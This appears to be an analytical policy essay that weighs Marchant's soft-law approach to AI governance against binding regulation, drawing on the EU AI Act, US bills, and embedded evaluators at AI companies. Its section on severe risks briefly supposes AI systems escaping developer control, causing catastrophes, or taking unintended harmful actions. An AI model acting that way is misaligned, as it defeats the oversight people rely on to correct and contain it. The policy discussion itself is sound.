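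His other answer draws on his own IEEE working group, which is drafting the P2863 standard and lets people take part without joining the IEEE. Standards meetings used to require travel, which kept out many academics, non-profits and people from developing countries. Because of the pandemic, the meetings moved online and became free to attend. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that philosophy graduate students now discussed the issues with an AI expert from a big company.

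This shows that a standards body can lower its barriers to participation, though the account comes from the group's chair and does not cover whose proposals ended up in the text. An employee whose company pays for the work can also continue it for years, which few students can afford to do.

Mueller and Yoo offer a fuller defence. They cite Marchant on the pacing problem and, like him, call their preferred approach second-best. Their main point is that critics should compare private standards with regulation as it exists. Companies lobby agencies too, and Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They also argue that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build applications on those models want different things, so they can check one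 another.

The comparison with agencies is useful, but it shows only that capture is widespread. Divisions within industry protect the public only where some companies gain from the stricter rule. If every company would save money by leaving out a test, no company has a reason to argue for it. Mueller and Yoo's more practical suggestion is to require consensus within each stakeholder group, which would have let civil society block the draft in their example. They also recommend targeted support for groups with few resources, more transparency and rules on conflicts of interest.

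As Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, more participants make agreement slower, and short deadlines shut out the groups with the fewest staff. Speed is one of Marchant's main reasons for preferring soft law, so each step he takes to answer the charge of capture reduces that advantage. Mueller and Yoo also separate standards from ethical principles, which they think give too little practical guidance to govern AI. Their defence therefore covers only about a tenth of the programmes in Marchant's database.

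Some readers may ask who paid for the research on soft law, as well as who writes the rules. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, and Gutierrez and colleagues, in their editorial, acknowledged the Charles Koch Foundation's grant to the Arizona State project. Another article from the project stated that the funder had no role in the study's design, analysis or the decision to publish. Two authors from the Charles Koch Institute, a sister organisation, contributed an article on facial recognition that favoured hard law for government use and soft law for commercial use. The project's database is public, so anyone can check its counts.

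### Accountability to voters

Hadfield and Clark do not think that more open committees would solve the deeper problem. They cite Gutierrez and Marchant's survey, but they are criticising Western governments' reliance on private standards in general. Their argument has five steps:

1. Rules for AI often have to trade one value against another, such as efficiency against economic stability.
2. In a democracy, such choices belong to people who are ultimately answerable to citizens.
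3. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements for AI into technical ones, so they leave the detail to standards bodies.
4. Standards bodies are private and answer to no electorate.
5. Private actors therefore make political choices, which Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit".

Much depends on how many AI rules fit the first step. Hadfield and Clark do not object to the safety standards for steam boilers that the private Franklin Institute produced in 1836, because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. They contrast these with a 2021 ISO report that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI. Legislatures, judges and juries have long argued over what counts as discrimination, and Hadfield and Clark think engineers should not settle it. The public also cannot easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI,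 under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

They would let engineers write standards that stop an autonomous vehicle from randomly losing control. This is close to the test case in Marchant's article on liability, so their objection barely applies to his best-developed example. It applies more strongly to standards on fairness or on the governance of a whole organisation, such as P2863. Under ISO 42001, which Colorado's original AI act recognised, a company sets its own objectives for matters like fairness, so its managers make the value judgement.

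Marchant's main reply is that Europe itself relies on soft law. This may show that his European critics are inconsistent, but it does not show that soft law is democratic. Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth (2023), who study European soft law, make the same complaint about the EU in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*. They warn that soft law used in place of EU legislation can undermine parliaments and neglect the views of the public.

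Mörth's own chapter in that handbook offers a more useful test, which is whether and how non-binding rules connect to representative democracy. A guideline from a minister who answers to parliament does fairly well, and Marchant can reasonably cite many such programmes in his favour. An IEEE standard does badly, however many people helped to write it. A state law that gives the standard weight in court provides part of the missing connection, because elected legislators chose to recognise the standard. That connection weakens if the standards body can later revise the text without another legislative vote.

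Wider participation therefore meets only part of the demand. Mueller and Yoo treat legitimacy largely as whether participants and the public accept the arrangement. Open meetings may well help with that, and they also bring in knowledge that companies lack or would rather not mention. But Hadfield and Clark ask who can be held to account. A philosophy student who joins the P2863 group represents nobody else, and citizens who dislike the result cannot vote out the student or the company's engineer.

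The Governance Coordinating Committee that Marchant and Wallach propose has the same limitation. It could expose ethics-washing by scoring how well programmes meet their own goals, and it could draw attention to groups that a programme had left out. But someone would still have to decide which goals deserve a high score. The committee would be another unelected body making such decisions unless a legislature created it and controlled its appointments.

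Under Hadfield and Clark's alternative, companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator. This would keep the technical work in the private sector but give the political choices to government. Elected authorities would set the outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents or no unjustified disparities in hiring. The regulators would compete to develop ways of achieving those outcomes, and governments would audit their results. A private regulator for banks, for instance, might automatically sample a bank's transactions and test its AI systems.

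The scheme is also open to capture, since a regulator that depends on its customers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Much would depend on whether governments could detect poor work and were willing to withdraw licences. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer, so he has a professional stake in how governments regulate the industry.

A larger difficulty is that regulatory markets need a statute to compel companies to take part. If Marchant is right that legislatures will be slow to pass one, Hadfield and Clark's scheme will be delayed just as ordinary regulation is. Until then, if a mixed committee doesn't set a standard, one company's managers will usually decide, and voters have no more say over them than over the committee.

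## Severe risks and the case for binding law

The long wait for statutes matters most for harms that courts can do little about, such as an engineered pandemic that an AI system helped to start, or a system that its developers can no longer control. A court can at least compensate someone whom a biased hiring tool rejected.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that existing governance lacked the means to prevent recklessness. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and their co-authors included Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed regulatory markets. Their paper concerns AI governance in general and is not a reply to Marchant. With its implicit steps filled in, their case against relying on soft law runs as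 follows:

1. Some harms from advanced AI could be so large or permanent that nobody could undo them or compensate the victims.
2. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers punish a company only after the harm, which in these cases is too late.
3. One developer that declines to take precautions may be enough to cause such a harm.
4. Precautions cost time and money, so competition punishes the developers who take them while their rivals do not.
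5. Public authorities therefore need the power to impose precautions on every developer of the most advanced systems, before the harm occurs.

Bengio has since gone further. In September 2025 he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits for AI by the end of 2026. A month later he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit. That advice is hard to reconcile with Soft Law 2.0, which relies partly on champions inside companies.

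Marchant could reply to the second step that companies foresee lawsuits and take care in advance. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. The company would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion of expected harm.

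The third step is where severe risks differ most from ordinary harms. If nine out of ten similar companies follow a code on biased hiring tools, the code may prevent about nine tenths of the harm. If ten developers could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35%. This figure is only illustrative, because real developers influence one another. Some dangers would also require more than one careless company.

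A national statute doesn't fully solve this problem either, because it may not reach a developer abroad. The argument is therefore a case for binding international rules, which are the hardest to obtain. The argument also depends on how likely such harms are. Someone who thinks they are extremely unlikely can accept the first four steps and still prefer soft law.

### What Marchant has said about severe risk

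Marchant listed existential risk among the problems that no existing agency covers. He also wrote in 2019 that isolated regulations would not be enough to deal with AI's "safety, ethical, military, and existential risks". He left the risks those regulations did not address to soft law for the short term, but did not explain how soft law would restrain a developer who ignored it.

His later remarks add little. In the Carnegie Council interview, he called military AI "really troubling" for many people, but said that he and Gutierrez had not done much work on it. His 2023 list of AI's risks includes privacy, bias and worker displacement, but not existential risk. None of these three sources contains a full reply to the objection. He also concedes much of the fourth step, since he regards guidelines that reduce profits as the hard case for soft law.

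Marchant's warning that a disaster might trigger "poorly-matched" regulation even supports the case for binding law, because it gives legislators a reason to write the rules calmly beforehand. His best remaining reply is that binding rules may not be available in time, especially between countries. In the interview he pointed out that international law has no police and no legislature, and that soft law developed there to fill the gap. This is a good reason to want soft law as well as treaties, but it does not show that soft law can contain a catastrophe.

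### Precursor, complement or substitute

Soft law can relate to hard law in three ways. As a precursor, it comes first and later shapes binding law or becomes part of it. As a complement, it works alongside binding law and supplies detail. As a substitute, it takes the place of rules that a government could have made binding. Marchant's statements include all three:

| Year | Marchant's position | Relation to hard law |
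|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Soft law fills a gap, provides experience for later regulation and sometimes hardens | Precursor |
| 2021 | Hard and soft law are "both essential", and regulation will grow step by step | Complement, perhaps also precursor |
| 2023 | US agencies apply old statutes, and soft law fills the "gaps, if not voids" | Complement, or substitute where no statute applies |
| 2025 | Private standards are the main tool for the safety of autonomous vehicles, and federal ones would be premature | Substitute, at least for now |
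| 2026 | State statutes should grant a liability shield for conformity with private standards | Complement, but substitute for detailed state rules |

These positions are consistent if the substitution is temporary. Marchant said of hard law in 2021, "We are not against that", and expected the United States to have many more regulatory programmes within fifteen years. His position on autonomous vehicles gives some indication of how temporary he means the substitution to be. In 2025 he wrote that the federal government had "prudently concluded" that safety standards for these vehicles would be premature and might do more harm than good.

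One of his reasons is that federal vehicle standards must use objective, repeatable tests. A manufacturer could easily design a vehicle to pass them, but the real danger lies in rare situations missing from the vehicle's training data. This is a serious objection to one kind of federal rule, but time would not remove it, so "premature" is an odd description. The objection also doesn't rule out other kinds of binding rule. The private standard UL 4600 already calls for manufacturers to write a safety case, and Congress could require them to submit one to an independent reviewer.

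Others who favour soft law set a different boundary between it and regulation. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, whose author thanks Marchant for feedback, says regulation is better suited to autonomous vehicles, because failures can kill people and development is slow enough for rule-makers to follow. It recommends soft law for faster-moving uses with lower stakes. By that test, a system that could cause a catastrophe needs binding rules because of the stakes, but changes too fast for detailed ones. A statute could address both problems by setting the duty and leaving the technical detail to standards.

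### Does soft law prepare statutes or delay them?

Europe provides some of the best evidence that soft law can harden into binding law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Wagner had criticised the plan for voluntary guidelines as an escape from regulation, but in this case they contributed to a statute.

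The European Commission's guidelines may also have delayed binding law. In April 2018, the Commission declined to propose the binding rules that many members of the European Parliament wanted and promised guidelines instead, as Marchant notes in his 2019 paper. It proposed the AI Act three years later. Nobody can know whether the Commission would have drafted a statute sooner without the guidelines, or whether an earlier statute would have been as good.

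American experience with soft law is mixed. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two frameworks from the Obama years. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016 officials matched federal agencies' annual audits to the framework's categories, and in 2017 an executive order required the agencies to use it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and several states wrote the framework into their safe harbour laws.

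The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights began in 2012 as a voluntary blueprint that President Obama said he hoped to put into law. Industry criticized a 2015 draft bill as too strict, while consumer groups objected to its loopholes. No member of Congress sponsored it.

Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The president controls federal agencies and their budgets, but the privacy principles were meant for companies across the economy. Even the Cybersecurity Framework remains voluntary for private infrastructure companies. Liu thinks the government could use its purchasing power as similar leverage over AI. That might influence many companies, but not a developer with no interest in government contracts, and the severe-risk argument is about such exceptions.

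California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is a closer case. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Act requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish such a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The statute clearly built on voluntary practice. But companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with what a leading developer spends on a model.

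Soft law can therefore help prepare a statute, and the record does not show that it usually delays one. Delay is most likely when nobody has said when the voluntary phase should end. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues accept voluntary commitments as an interim measure. They want companies to promise specific precautions if their models reach specific dangerous capabilities, and regulators to use the best of these promises to write rules for everyone. Marchant asked in 2021 when governments should rely on soft law and when on hard law, but he did not say what should trigger a move from one to the other.

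### The EU AI Act

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators had mainly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The European Union instead passed a binding law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must meet detailed requirements. Systems at the next level must meet transparency requirements, and most others face no new rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

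Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Legiscope's *EU AI Act Effective Dates*. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, officials have been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards, fine its provider up to 3% of turnover or order the model off the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These powers answer much of the severe-risk objection within Europe, because they apply to every provider on the European market and officials can use them before a disaster. The Commission still prefers to begin with technical discussions.

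Even this statute depends heavily on soft law. Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), systems and models that conform to harmonised standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements those standards cover. Harmonised standards are private standards that the Commission requests from European standards bodies and lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption. The presumption resembles Marchant's proposed liability shield, but it applies to compliance with the Act rather than compensation for injured people.

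Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead, which most of the relevant providers signed. It helps them show how they meet their duties, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards can do that, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for these models. The code is a complement to binding law in the strict sense, because developers who refuse to sign it still have the same legal duties.

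Marchant commented on the Act while it was still a proposal. In 2021 he called the contrast between Europe and the United States "an interesting experiment". He said that Europe's heavy-handed rules had left it with basically no biotechnology industry, but acknowledged the European hope that responsible AI would be more successful. He stressed that the proposal included codes of conduct, particularly for lower-risk uses. In 2023 he again placed industry standards in the lower tier and called the effects of the European and Chinese frameworks uncertain. He understated his own case, because standards matter most in the high-risk tier.

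The high-risk standards were also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development.

By then the EU had changed the timetable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Its European Union recitals give the lack of standards and guidance as a reason for the delay, along with the late establishment of national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

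| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
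| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Marchant can argue from this history that even a willing legislature needed more than six years to get from a proposal to working rules on high-risk uses, and that it needed private standards to do so. Rangone (2026), in *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, adds that the EU designed its risk categories before generative AI and may struggle to fit new uses into them. Marchant's critics can argue that the Act already bans some practices outright and gives officials power over the most advanced models, which no voluntary code could do.

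The delay also counts against Marchant's claim that soft law is fast, since slow standards held up the statute. Legislators could have let the rules apply before the standards were ready, but they judged the cost to companies too high. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus is mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time. The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so it weakened protection against biased hiring tools more than protection against catastrophe.

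### Marchant's forecasts and American law

Marchant later made his 2019 forecast more specific. In 2021 he said the United States was unlikely to get a single AI statute or agency, but would see more and more individual state and federal regulations. In 2023 he added that Congress would probably not make major changes without a serious accident or abuse.

For Congress these forecasts have held for almost eight years. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were pending in early December 2026, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

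- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Congress has passed none of these bills. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the kind of law the severe-risk argument supports, since it would apply before release and to companies that would never comply voluntarily.

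State legislation fits Marchant's forecast of piecemeal regulation. New York followed California in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Both states legislated without an AI catastrophe to prompt them. State law is vulnerable, however, because a December 2025 executive order seeks to limit the states' authority over AI.

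Marchant was less accurate about international law. He wrote in February 2023 that no binding treaty on AI was likely soon. The Council of Europe opened one for signature in September 2024, though a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

As Marchant predicted, the federal government has so far kept relying on soft law. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, as Liu describes it, invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for a government assessment up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and a developer that expects a bad assessment can decline to take part. Some policy groups immediately asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory. Liu considers the order a good start but thinks policy should go further.

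### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies now give outsiders internal access, though no law requires it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

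OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements are much stronger than a statement of principles. They provide the external scrutiny that Marchant and Gutierrez found in few programmes, and evaluators on the inside may notice a danger before it hurts anyone. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their independence and power. A bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may inspect, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR's staff can publish a warning, but neither announcement gives evaluators the power to stop a release.

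The arrangements also cover only companies that agreed to them, so for now a developer can avoid outside evaluation by not inviting evaluators. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, evaluators would answer to the government, and a company could not turn them away. If Congress passed it, the 2026 agreements would be a good example of soft law hardening into binding law, as Marchant expects.
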